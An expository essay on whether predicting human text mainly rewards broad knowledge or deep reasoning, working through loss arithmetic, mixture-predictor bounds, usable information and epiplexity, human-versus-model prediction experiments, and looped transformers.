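# Breadth of expertise versus depth of reasoning in what text prediction demands

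## Two answers to what predicting human text requires

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it. The first stage of building one is *next-token prediction*. Developers show the network a passage, and it assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word). They then adjust the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. They repeat this over an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is the token that comes next in it.

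People disagree about what predicting human text well requires. One answer stresses breadth. Hardly anyone knows both Brazilian tax law and the chemistry of pottery glazes, but a predictor of everyone's text needs some of each, so training may mostly reward combining what many people know. The other stresses depth, on the grounds that some text is so hard to predict that a good enough predictor would have to reason further than the person who wrote it.

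### Loss, base models and later training

The score that training tries to lower is the *loss*. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, builds it up from the *surprisal* of a single token, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A token with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, a token with probability 1/8 costs 3 bits, and a token the model was certain of costs nothing. The loss is the average over a text of $T$ tokens:

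$$\ell = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

If a model predicting the sentence "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of Kenya" gives "rainy" a probability of 1/64, "capital" 1/2 and "Kenya" 1/4, its losses on those three tokens are 6, 1 and 2 bits, an average of 3. Doubling the probability of any one of them lowers the total by exactly one bit, whether the token depends on a fact about Africa or a guess about the weather. Much of the case for breadth depends on this.

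(Greene's total is also the smallest number of bits in which someone holding the model could store the text. That is why researchers treat prediction and compression as the same problem. *Perplexity*, a word that turns up a lot in this literature, is the same quantity on another scale.)

A *base model* is the model developers have at the end of this stage. They then usually train it further, mainly by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces answers and receives a reward for good ones. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this second stage with teaching models to solve science problems and write code, among other things, and notes that pretraining loss does not depend on it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly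 equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149; much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, regards the later methods as mostly ways of *harnessing* an intelligence that comes from training the predictor. On either view, an impressive result from a finished product is weak evidence about text prediction unless someone has separated the effects of the two stages.

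### What "breadth" and "depth" mean

*Breadth* is command of what many different authors know and can do, including the ability to pick the right source for a question. *Depth of reasoning* is the number of dependent steps (steps that need the result of the one before) it takes to reach a conclusion that the text so far does not state. Recalling that ethanol boils at 78 °C takes some learning but no chain of steps, whereas a seating puzzle (Anna is not next to Ben, Ben is opposite whoever ordered the fish, and so on) can be solved without any learning, in quite a few steps.

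There are also two standards of depth. A predictor *matches the deepest author* if it can follow any chain of steps that at least one author could follow. It is *deeper than any author* if it can reach conclusions that no author could reach.

Breadth alone can technically satisfy that second definition. If a chemist publishes one premise and a historian publishes another, someone who reads both may draw, in one short step, a conclusion that neither could have reached. That conclusion is new because the reader has read widely. A cleaner test of depth is a conclusion that an author would have missed even with all the relevant facts available.

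### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that predicting text "requires" some kind of intelligence may be talking about perfect prediction, and so about what a system would need to reach the lowest possible loss. That minimum is above zero because some of what people write is unpredictable on any evidence. Nobody knows what it is, a caveat that Pachocki attaches to OpenAI's own measurements, according to Yang Liang (2026) in the Chinese outlet DoNews. At this limit, the requirements include anything that one could in principle compute from the preceding text, however absurd the computation.

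They might instead be talking about which changes would next lower the loss of a predictor about as good as existing ones, and by how much. How often an ability is needed then matters as much as how difficult it is. An ability that saves a hundredth of a bit on every token lowers the loss a thousand times more than one that saves ten bits once in a million tokens.

Or they might mean what a real network, with finite size and finite text, learns. Training changes the weights a little at a time and can miss things that would lower the loss. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Nagarajan and Bachmann, 2024) describes classes of task on which the standard training procedure can fail to produce an accurate next-token predictor. The network is also limited to a fixed number of serial steps in each *forward pass*, the single run that predicts one token. It gets more steps when it writes out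 intermediate work before its answer (*written reasoning*).

Published loss figures do little to settle whether predicting human text demands breadth of expertise or depth of reasoning. By Yang's account, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's measure and GPT-4 about 0.91, and at about 0.76 models could solve many long-open mathematical problems. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the figure has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. They also note that OpenAI measures it on a fixed sample of its own codebase, which is very different from human text in general. Lower loss and greater ability go together, but a single average can't show how much of a given fall came from knowing more and how much from reasoning further. It also leaves out whatever reinforcement learning contributed.

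### The case for depth

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky responds to a common reassurance that GPTs, OpenAI's line of language models, only imitate human text and so can't become smarter than the humans who wrote it. His reply is based on an asymmetry between producing text and predicting it.

Suppose a web page lists numbers in the order *product, first prime, second prime*. The person who made the list picked 89 and 97, multiplied them, and wrote 8633 in front. A predictor reading the list in order has to factor 8633 to produce the 89. With two-digit primes, this takes a few minutes with a pencil. With primes hundreds of digits long, it is so hard that much of the world's encryption relies on it, though the person making the list still only has to multiply. Yudkowsky adds a similar example, a list that gives the *hash* of a text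 (a code that is easy to compute from the text but very hard to reverse) before the text itself.

Nobody expects a language model to get good at those, so the ordinary examples matter more. The results section of a scientific paper records what happened in an experiment. The scientists only had to observe it, but a predictor given the methods section has to work out what will happen. A writer may spend an hour on a rap battle, while the network gets a fixed number of steps per token. People make mistakes without effort, but predicting which mistake a person will make requires understanding them rather well, and the predictor need not be equally error-prone.

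The July 2026 essay *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* discusses an example from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in which doctors write up patients with a new disease that none of them understands. One doctor records that a bat farmer arrives with a cough and later spikes a fever. The essay argues that a model predicts "spikes a fever" better if it has built a theory of the disease.

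Perhaps the theory is needed, but a table of how often coughing bat farmers went on to develop a fever would achieve much of the same reduction in loss, and compiling one takes wide reading. The theory helps more than the table with patients the table doesn't cover, such as those on an unfamiliar drug. How strongly the loss rewards the theory depends on how often such patients appear in the text.

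Cleo Nardo had already argued against the same reassurance on different grounds in *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* (2022), where GPT-N stands for some future model in the series. Nardo argues that modelling the humans who wrote a text isn't always enough to predict it, so a model can have an incentive to know or do things those humans couldn't. The world people write about also shapes what they write, and humans are "just the bits of the universe that touch the keyboard". For example, if the internet contains many games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, then a model that played superhuman chess would have a lower loss on the internet, even though humans posted the games. Nardo accepts that the network may be unable to learn chess at that level, but argues that this wouldn't follow from the fact that humans wrote the text.

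That seems right, but the Stockfish example shows less about depth than it first appears to, because Stockfish in effect wrote some of the training text. A model that learned to play like Stockfish would play better than every human author, but it would only have matched the deepest source in its training text. Records of experiments are a better illustration because no author, human or machine, worked out the answer beforehand.

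Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a different answer in 2023 when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that next-token prediction might match human performance but never surpass it. Sutskever said you could ask a smart enough network what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do, even if no such person exists. He argued that predicting tokens well means understanding the reality that produced them, including people's thoughts and feelings and how these lead to what they do. A model that understood this, he said, could work out what someone with an unheard-of combination of traits would do, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

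Sutskever's claim is about what networks learn and how they generalise. The training text contains nothing by the imaginary sage, so training never tests the extrapolation. The text does contain many ordinary people's guesses at what a sage would say, and a model could lower its loss by predicting those guesses. Sutskever may be right that the understanding carries over, but low loss on human text doesn't guarantee it.

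### Objections, and Yudkowsky's answer

Some critics of Yudkowsky's post accepted its main conclusion. Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, agreed that the intelligence needed to predict the internet is not limited to the human level. But he objected to how Yudkowsky moved from there to the stronger claim that the task GPTs train on is harder than "being an actual human". Kulveit argued that human brains spend much of their effort predicting sensory input, and that this task is also unbounded, because doing it perfectly would require understanding everything in the observable universe that can be understood. Scott Alexander also compares the brain's sensory prediction to text prediction in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. Since both tasks are limitless, we can't learn about the systems by comparing how hard the tasks are. We have to look at how each system is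 built and how much it can compute.

The same thread, in the copy of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of someone offered a million dollars to prove that P ≠ NP in the next five minutes. The task is extremely hard and the reward is large, but the offer doesn't make the person any smarter.

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, offered a version of this argument based on rock-paper-scissors. In his game, a player sees the opponent's move beforehand, but under strong encryption. Perfect play requires breaking the cipher, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But if you train a player and it wins a third of its games, you learn nothing interesting about that player from the difficulty of perfect play.

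Christiano also asked whether a model does its best thinking *in order to* predict what a human would say or *by* predicting what a human would say, which the loss doesn't settle. One could compare asking the model directly how a news story will turn out with asking it to predict a person who reasons step by step about the outcome. If the step-by-step version does better, then some of the model's ability comes from copying useful reasoning steps that people write down. Christiano thought each method would be smarter in some respects, since models have tacit knowledge about news that people lack, but expected copying human steps to be more useful for most economically relevant work. At the theoretical limit, a model would be smart in its own right and would gain almost nothing from copying, but Christiano expected AI to transform the world well before then.

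Yudkowsky replied that the post had a narrower target than Kulveit supposed. It answers "Nope" to the argument that imitating humans never requires abilities humans lack, so a system trained on human text can't acquire them. According to the post, being human is not enough to solve the task. Another commenter restated this as a fact that holds for practically all tasks, including computing digits of pi and playing chess, but that many people get wrong. Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant this. A later reviewer accused the post of advertising a bold claim while defending a modest one, and added that the question had little practical importance by 2024 because developers were using so much besides plain text prediction.

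The modest claim still holds, since a predictor at human level can gain bits by reasoning better. None of the examples shows how many. Training pushes hard towards depth if the gain is large, but if it is very small, there is still some push and other influences on training outweigh it.

### The case for breadth

On an ordinary page, a good reader can tell within a few sentences that the author is, say, a retired British engineer complaining about a boiler. Knowing this settles the spelling, narrows the vocabulary, and suggests which facts and mistakes will come up. Each of these makes nearly every later token a little easier to predict, but a hard inference helps only where its conclusion appears, and quite often the author has already written out the steps that lead there.

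Ward A, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, used the sentence about Nairobi to make a closely related point. People use it to test whether the model knows the country, but the loss counts "rainy" and "capital" just the same. Ward A thought that GPT-2, a small, early OpenAI model, was already past human level on almost all text outside the narrow part people care about, such as answers to maths tests and long-range coherence in stories. Ward A concluded that human-centred tests underrate these systems. But the observation also suggests that most of the reward in training has little to do with difficult reasoning.

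Kulveit called GPT-4 "width superhuman". Its task is roughly to model the written output of all of humanity, and no single human mind is suited to that, much as no single shop assistant could recommend products to a hundred million customers. Kulveit thought humanity as a whole might well beat it if each person had one other person to study in depth. Kulveit rated the model below humans at drawing abstractions from examples, since it needed more data to learn a pattern. A commenter on Nardo's post pointed out that human experts specialise, so a system that only matched every expert in that expert's own field would be far more capable than any one of them.

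Together, these points suggest a system with very broad knowledge and ordinary depth of reasoning, which would still be formidable. The depth required may be more than ordinary, though, because authors skip steps, and a predictor has to supply those steps to match the deepest authors.

The weakness of the breadth answer is that broad knowledge can only reduce loss so far. Once a predictor has identified the author and learned what that author knows, the remaining loss comes partly from noise and partly from inferences the predictor fails to make. The better the predictor gets, the more of its possible improvement has to come from inference. According to Yang's summary, Pachocki suggests something similar, that a tiny fall in loss could bring a large jump in intelligence when a predictor is close to the lowest achievable loss. Nobody knows what that lowest loss is, so nobody can say how close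 predictors are to it.

### What each answer leads one to expect

Chess is a good test because a strong engine can grade every move. On the breadth view, a model trained only on weak players' games can outplay each of them, because they usually make different blunders and the most probable move tends to avoid these. It should not find long combinations that none of the players could see, whereas on the depth view it sometimes will. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, the commenter titotal expected Stockfish to crush any model trained only on human games. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give the outcome before the events, so a model trained on games with the winner's name at the top might play better than its sources if White was listed as the winner in the prompt.

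Suppose an invented world where each simulated specialist knows one region of the facts. Under both answers, a model trained to predict the specialists' text should combine what they know. The answers differ on whether it should also make long chains of inference from that combined knowledge. If predicting text well requires deep reasoning, letting a model reason in writing before it predicts ordinary prose should lower its loss substantially. Otherwise, the loss should hardly fall outside mathematics and similar subjects. Forecasting neuroscience results closely matches Yudkowsky's example of the results section, but it may be a weaker test than it appears, because thousands of earlier papers may already contain the pattern, in which case success would fit either answer.

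A model that predicts planetary orbits accurately might have found the law behind them or might have learned many good approximations. On the depth view, a model trained only on old books should get some way towards discoveries their writers never made, while on the breadth view it should stop about where they did. In the mathematical proofs of 2026, the breadth view would lead us to expect new combinations of known methods from distant fields, and the depth view ideas with no obvious precedent. Even if a proof contained such an idea, it could have come from either text prediction or the reinforcement learning that followed.

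## A worked calculation: what many authors cost and what one hard inference saves

Suppose someone has already built a good predictor for every author who might have written a document. Let $P_i(x)$ be the probability that author $i$'s predictor gives to the whole document $x$. All that's missing is the author's name. A *mixture predictor* gets around this by giving each author a starting weight $w_i$ (the weights add up to 1) and averaging:

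$$P(x)=\sum_i w_i\,P_i(x)$$

No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as big as any single term, and $P(x)\ge w_iP_i(x)$. Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides turns the probabilities into bits and reverses the inequality:

$$-\log_2 P(x)\;\le\;-\log_2 P_i(x)\;-\;\log_2 w_i$$

The left side is the mixture's total loss on the document. The first term on the right is the loss of author $i$'s own predictor, so not knowing the author adds at most $-\log_2 w_i$. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives the same short derivation of the bound. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) has a similar result, in which the extra loss depends on the weight and not on the length of the text.

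With $2^{30}$ authors (a little over a billion), all weighted equally, the extra loss is at most 30 bits per document. For a 1,000-token document, that is at most 0.03 bits per token. Doubling the number of authors raises the maximum by one bit, so a billion billion authors would add only about 60 bits.

The mixture identifies the author gradually. After each token, it multiplies every author's weight by the probability that author's predictor gave the token, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose the author is the British engineer with the boiler, and on 30 of the tokens his predictor gave twice the probability that the rest of the mixture did. His weight relative to everyone else's has then doubled 30 times, from one in a billion to about even. Ten more such tokens make it about 1,000 to 1. Hutter proves in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* that the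 mixture's predictions converge to those of the true source if that source is in the mixture.

The number of extra bits is exactly $\log_2$ of the author's final weight divided by the starting weight, so the mixture needs extra bits only for what the text reveals about its author. A parking notice that fits a million authors equally well takes about 10 extra bits rather than 30.

In a forum thread, the predictor incurs this extra loss again roughly whenever someone new joins in. The loss is larger for an author missing from the mixture, because the nearest match won't fit perfectly. Still, not knowing who is writing adds little loss, and the main difficulty is getting good $P_i$, which the bound takes as given.

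### What a fact and a sum are worth

The frequencies below are invented for illustration.

Suppose that once in every 100 tokens the text depends on a fact, and that knowing the fact saves 10 bits. That lowers the average loss by 10/100, or 0.1 bits per token. Now suppose that once in every 100,000 tokens the text gives the five-digit answer to a multiplication, such as 312 × 147 = 45,864. If a predictor treats every digit as equally likely, its loss on the answer is $5\log_2 10\approx 16.6$ bits. Doing the multiplication removes that loss, which lowers the average by 16.6/100,000, or about 0.00017 bits per token. Knowing the facts therefore lowers the average loss about 600 times as much as doing the multiplications.

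Even this overstates how much the long multiplication saves. Rounding to 300 × 150 gives a first digit of 4, and 2 × 7 = 14 gives a last digit of 4. These two easy steps recover about 6.6 of the 16.6 bits, which leaves only 10 for the rest of the multiplication.

A saving of 0.00017 is too small to see in a comparison of two training runs. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports on a 50-million-parameter model trained with five different random seeds, which changed only the starting weights and the order of the data. The losses had a standard deviation of about 0.0027, some sixteen times the saving. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on three different samples of text varied by 0.00021 to 0.00318, depending on the training settings. (These figures are probably in nats, the usual unit, which are worth 1.44 bits each. That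 would make the gap wider.)

Training doesn't have this problem, because it works from the loss on individual tokens. When the next token is the answer to a multiplication, a model that can't multiply is badly wrong, and the gradient is large. Such tokens are rare, so the average loss may reward depth only weakly, but it keeps rewarding depth past human level because there are still bits to gain.

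The comparison is unfair in that it sets a whole category of facts against one kind of sum. A single fact, such as the boiling point of ethanol, comes up far less than once in 100 tokens and could easily be worth less than multiplication. The model also has to store each fact separately, whereas one procedure covers all 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes this point with the text "2534 + 7261 =", where memorising answers becomes very inefficient once the numbers are large enough. Rarity reduces the value of obscure facts as much as that of hard reasoning, and a way of reasoning that helps with many kinds of text might be worth thousands of facts.

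Michaud and colleagues built a theory of training on this sort of accounting. They suppose that a network learns in discrete pieces, each a fact or a skill, and that a well-trained network first learns the pieces that lower the loss most. In the simplest version, every piece lowers the loss by the same amount when it is useful, so its value depends only on how often it is useful. If these frequencies follow a power law (a few pieces are useful all the time and a very long tail hardly ever), then the average loss also falls as a power law as the network learns more pieces, which is roughly what happens in real models. They measured an exponent of 0.083. Taken at face value, this means that halving the removable part of the loss takes about 4,000 times as many pieces, most of them rarely useful.

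"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tested its proposed mechanism by training small networks on 500 artificial subtasks, some of which came up much more often than others. Each subtask was to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits of a 100-bit string was odd or even. Networks with more data or more neurons learned more of the subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. They learned each one quite suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly. But all 500 were equally hard, so the experiment doesn't show how a subtask's frequency trades off against the number of steps it takes. The pattern was also less clear in real text, where the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes rather than at one.

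They also measured the loss of real language models on about 10 million tokens. Most tokens had almost no loss, and the average came mainly from tokens with a loss of 5 to 10 bits. The same loss could arise because the model doesn't know a fact, because it failed to draw a conclusion, or because the author wrote something on a whim.

### Where depth enters

The mixture bound compares the mixture with $P_i$, and evaluating $P_i$ may take a lot of computation. Suppose author $i$ is an accountant who lists forty expenses and then always gives the correct total. A good predictor of this accountant has to give that total a probability near 1, and the only general way to do that is to add up the forty numbers. The bound also holds if $P_i$ is replaced by a crude predictor, which predicts only that a total comes next and roughly how big it will be, but then it guarantees much less. The bound guarantees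 a loss within 30 bits of the accurate $P_i$'s only if the predictor can redo the accountant's sums.

Even finding the right author could take a lot of computation. Computing the sum over authors literally would mean running a billion predictors on every token. A real network has to share most of the computation between them, which is possible because even authors in different fields, such as engineers and accountants, spell most words the same way.

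So far, the predictor only has to match its authors. It needs more reasoning ability than any of them had when they got their content by some means other than reasoning. The simplest such means is observation, as in the results sections that *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* uses as an example, where authors write down the results they observed.

A writer can also choose the answer first. A novelist picks the murderer and then writes the clues, while a reader has to work back from the clues to the murderer. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues take this example from Sutskever in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026). A teacher who picks $x=7$ and then makes up an equation with that solution has the same advantage over the class.

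In *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) study a generator that carries $k$ bits of private information from one token to the next. They prove that a system that sees only the text can produce nearly the same distribution, but their construction makes it about $2^k$ times larger. That is a factor of about a thousand for ten private bits and a billion for thirty. In the worst case, no method that estimates the private information from independent samples can avoid an increase of this kind. These worst cases come from cryptography, whereas clues to a novelist's secret build up over hundreds of pages, so a reader can usually make some progress without testing every possibility.

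Authors can also take their time and work in any order. A scientist may spend a year on a project and write the abstract last, though it comes first on the page. Arnon and colleagues show how much order can matter. A generator that may insert tokens anywhere can easily produce a number followed by its prime factors, by writing the factors first and then inserting their product in front. A left-to-right predictor has to start from the product and find the factors, with only a few serial steps for each token.

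The predictor can also accept the loss. If a mystery has six equally plausible suspects, giving each a probability of 1/6 adds $\log_2 6\approx 2.6$ bits of loss when the culprit is named. Over a novel of 100,000 tokens, that is 0.000026 bits per token, and the name is easy to predict after the reveal. A model could therefore be very bad at working out who did it and still have a very low average loss on detective fiction.

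Sometimes there is no practical alternative. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) shows that for some kinds of text, scoring a complete string is easy but computing the probability of the next symbol is NP-hard. A difficult logic puzzle followed by its solution is an example, because checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, more training doesn't help unless the model's size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text.

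Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, start from a similar difficulty, with the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are", but prove a more encouraging result. If a checker that reads the next $k$ tokens flags the model's text more often than real text, by a margin $\alpha$, then making the flagged continuations less likely lowers the model's loss by at least $\alpha^2/4k$ per token. For a checker that catches faulty derivations with a margin of 0.1, looking 100 tokens ahead, the guaranteed reduction is 0.000025 nats per token, or about 0.00004 bits. This is tiny, but it stays above zero as long as the checker can distinguish the model's text from real text. Cao and Vempala conclude that if a network has the lowest loss possible for its size, and a slightly larger one would do hardly any better, no small checker can reliably tell its text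 from real text.

The theorem assumes that someone finds the lowest-loss network (a recurrent one, in the proof), but ordinary training may not find it. The network may also need a running time exponential in $k$, which is why the theorem can be true despite the factoring example. Wrong factors can be detected by multiplying them, so the network has to produce the right ones, but under the theorem it can run long enough to search for them.

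### What a limited predictor can use

Standard information theory ignores all this effort. An encrypted message carries a great deal of information about the sender's plans, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For anyone else it might as well be noise. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore define information relative to a set $\mathcal V$ of predictors that someone is able to use. The uncertainty about $Y$ given $X$ is the lowest expected loss that any of them can reach:

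$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\;\mathbb E\left[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\right]$$

The *usable information* in $X$ about $Y$ is how far seeing $X$ lowers this figure:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

For predictors that can multiply, "312 × 147 =" contains about 16.6 bits of usable information about the answer. It contains about 6.6 bits for predictors that can do only the two easy steps, and none for those that know no arithmetic. Adding predictors to $\mathcal V$ can lower the best achievable loss but never raise it. So a limited predictor's minimum loss is higher than that of perfect prediction, and further computation could reduce the loss by up to the difference.

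Xu and colleagues point out that computation can create usable information, though it can't create information in the ordinary sense. Decrypting the message creates usable information, and so does writing out the steps of a long multiplication. The question already determines every step, but writing each one down makes the next line easier to predict.

Usable information measures how well a predictor can do, but leaves out how much it had to learn to get there. Finzi and colleagues separate the two. Among all programs that run within a time limit $T$, they take the one that gives the shortest total description of the data $X$, counting both the program and the surprises left over:

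$$P^\star=\arg\min_{P\in\mathcal P_T}\left\{|P|+\mathbb E\left[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

The length of that program, $|P^\star|$, is the *epiplexity* of the data, meaning the structure that a predictor with this much computing power can extract. The second term is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that still looks random to it. Good pseudorandom digits have almost no epiplexity and nearly the maximum entropy, even though a short program produced them. (Epiplexity is a way of measuring data, and *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that the current estimates of it don't supply a cheap signal to train on directly.)

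Finzi and colleagues use these definitions to argue against the view that a model trained to match some data can learn only what went into making it. In one experiment, a simple program generates strings of 512 symbols from an alphabet of eight. It draws each symbol by looking up the previous one in a table of probabilities for what comes next. The network is given the table with some entries missing, followed by the string. To predict well, it has to look up the entries it is given and estimate the missing ones by counting which symbols have followed which so far, something the generator never does. The network learned the lookup first and then the counting, and its loss matched the best that the two methods together could achieve. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was missing than when the network was given all or none of it.

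This shows that, in principle, a predictor may need a method that the process behind its data doesn't contain. But counting is a shallow method. It takes very few dependent steps, and people do it all the time.

In another, more demanding experiment, they applied a simple rule called Rule 30 four times to a row of 32 cells, and the network had to predict the result from the starting row with $h$ cells hidden. Its loss approached $h$ bits, which is what the mixture bound gives for $2^h$ equally weighted candidates. The computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with $h$, as one would expect if the network were trying every way of filling in the hidden cells. So making the hard inference lowered the loss here too, but the computation it required soon became prohibitive.

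Chess records give a less artificial case. Finzi and colleagues trained some models on games with the moves first and the final position last, and others with the final position first. The second order is harder because the model has to infer how the game could have reached that position. Models trained this way ended with a higher loss but more epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, they did about as well as the other models on chess puzzles and were clearly better at judging which side had the advantage, because the harder prediction had taught them more about the board.

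But more structure needn't mean more reasoning. In a last experiment, networks predicted the state of a row of cells many updates ahead under a different rule, Rule 54, which produces shapes that travel and collide. One kind of network worked through the intermediate states, and the other had to give the final state directly. With limited computing power the direct kind did better, apparently by learning a growing stock of shapes and what happens when they collide. Beyond a certain amount of computation the step-by-step kind suddenly overtook it and epiplexity dropped, probably because the step-by-step network had learned to apply the rule repeatedly and so had less to learn than the direct one.

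## Low loss without strong reasoning: a guessing game and networks of equal loss

If learning common facts and stock phrases lowers the average loss far more than learning to do hard arithmetic does, a model could predict text very well and still reason badly, as some models did by 2022.

### People against models

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people play a guessing game. Some worked for or advised Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, and others came from a Facebook group. The researchers paid them $30 an hour. A website showed each player a random stretch of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The player typed the token that seemed most likely to come next, saw the real one, and then guessed the one after that.

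The players made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, was right 56% of the time on the same text, though the team's original forum post, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, gives GPT-3's accuracy as 49%. GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, scored higher than every player.

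The loss depends on probabilities and not on best guesses, though, and nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens. So a second experiment estimated people's probabilities indirectly. Each of 54 players read up to 120 tokens of text and saw two candidates for the next token, one real and one generated by GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model. The player then said how likely the first candidate was to be the real one, choosing from 11 options between 1% and 99%. Someone who answers 80% thinks that candidate is four times as likely as the other. If $h(x\mid c)$ is the probability a person gives to token $x$ after the text $c$, these ratios are enough to recover the probability of the real token $y$, because the probabilities of all the tokens add up to 1:

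$$h(y\mid c)=\left(\sum_x \frac{h(x\mid c)}{h(y\mid c)}\right)^{-1}$$

Most of the sum comes from a few likely tokens, so the researchers estimated it from about ten samples per text. They weighted each sample to correct for how often GPT-2 small produces it. By this measure, people predicted worse than GPT-2 small and, according to the original post, worse than a two-layer toy model.

The first experiment is the better evidence. The second assumes that everyone has the same probabilities in mind, and some players found the scoring hard to understand. A few overconfident answers can also make a person look like a terrible predictor. (There is an error in the other direction too, since with so few samples the method tends to flatter whoever it measures.)

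The models that won these games were not good reasoners. People wrote more coherent text than GPT-2, and some people still beat every language model on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, which rewards attention to many features of text that don't affect whether it makes sense. Nagarajan and Bachmann add that the models may have won because they store more general knowledge than people do, and could still be poor at planning.

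### Were the players just out of practice?

The first reply to the forum post raised an obvious objection, that nobody has trained for years at guessing tokens. When people call AlphaGo superhuman at Go, they are comparing it with the best players from a large population, who had trained for years.

Seven of the players made more than 500 guesses each, over about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%. So a few hours of practice doesn't help much, and neither does having around half a minute to think about each token. But five hours is very little practice compared with what Go players do. Part of the gap between people and models may also come from the odd way models split text into tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap shrank considerably. They couldn't tell whether this was because whole words are more natural to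 guess or because the filter removed many rare names, which models are good at predicting. They thought some people could beat the smaller models with enough practice, but that even the best people were very unlikely to beat much larger ones.

The objection is fair as a complaint about the word "superhuman", but it matters less to the question of what low loss requires. GPT-Neo-125M reached its loss with whatever reasoning it had, and that loss would have been the same even if a champion guesser had beaten it. The players' better reasoning did not make up for knowing less about word frequencies and stock phrases. The objection does leave open whether good reasoning would give a further advantage to someone who had learned these as well as the model had.

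Newer comparisons mostly give the same result. In *Entropy of Ukrainian*, Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) recruited 184 volunteers to play Claude Shannon's 1951 version of the game. Players see the first 70 characters of a sentence and guess the next letter until they get it right, and the number of tries gives an estimate of their loss in bits per character. The sentences came from news articles published after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. People's loss was at most about 1.20 bits per character, while the loss of Google's Gemma 3 models ranged from 0.98 (the smallest model) to 0.72 (the largest).

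The figure for people depends heavily on which sessions it includes. It leaves out the worst 65%, on the grounds that many volunteers weren't really trying. Including all but a few suspiciously good sessions would make it 1.83, and leaving out the worst 80% would make it 0.90, better than the smallest Gemma. The number of tries also gives only a range, whose lower end is about 0.60. The models probably predict better than almost everyone, but we can't tell from this experiment how they compare with the best possible human player.

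Perhaps people predict words better than they can report. Reading times can test this, because readers slow down at words they didn't expect. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025), Oh and Linzen report that up to about 2022, the better a language model predicted text, the better its probabilities matched people's reading times. With newer models, the match gets worse as prediction improves, because the models give high probabilities to words that still surprise readers.

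Oh and Linzen attribute this mainly to memory. A child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. The mismatch is especially large for proper names, such as "Tupelo" in a sentence about where Elvis Presley was born. When a passage is repeated, models can also recall its exact wording from thousands of words back and give each word a probability close to 1, which people can't do. Some of this evidence is only correlational, but the advantages Oh and Linzen identify are in knowing and remembering more, not in following longer chains of reasoning.

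### Running the same layers again

People and models differ in too many ways, so it is cleaner to compare networks that train on the same text and differ only in design.

Most language models are *transformers*, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so the number of layers limits how many steps the network can take in a forward pass. Normally, adding layers also adds parameters, which gives the network more room to store facts. A *looped transformer* adds steps without adding parameters by running the same layers several times. Four layers run six times take as many steps as 24 separate layers, with a sixth of the layer parameters.

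*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) first tests looping on artificial problems. One was to add 32 three-digit numbers and give the total immediately. A one-layer network never got it right. One layer run 12 times was right 99.6% of the time, nearly as often as 12 separate layers, so addition apparently takes many steps but very few parameters.

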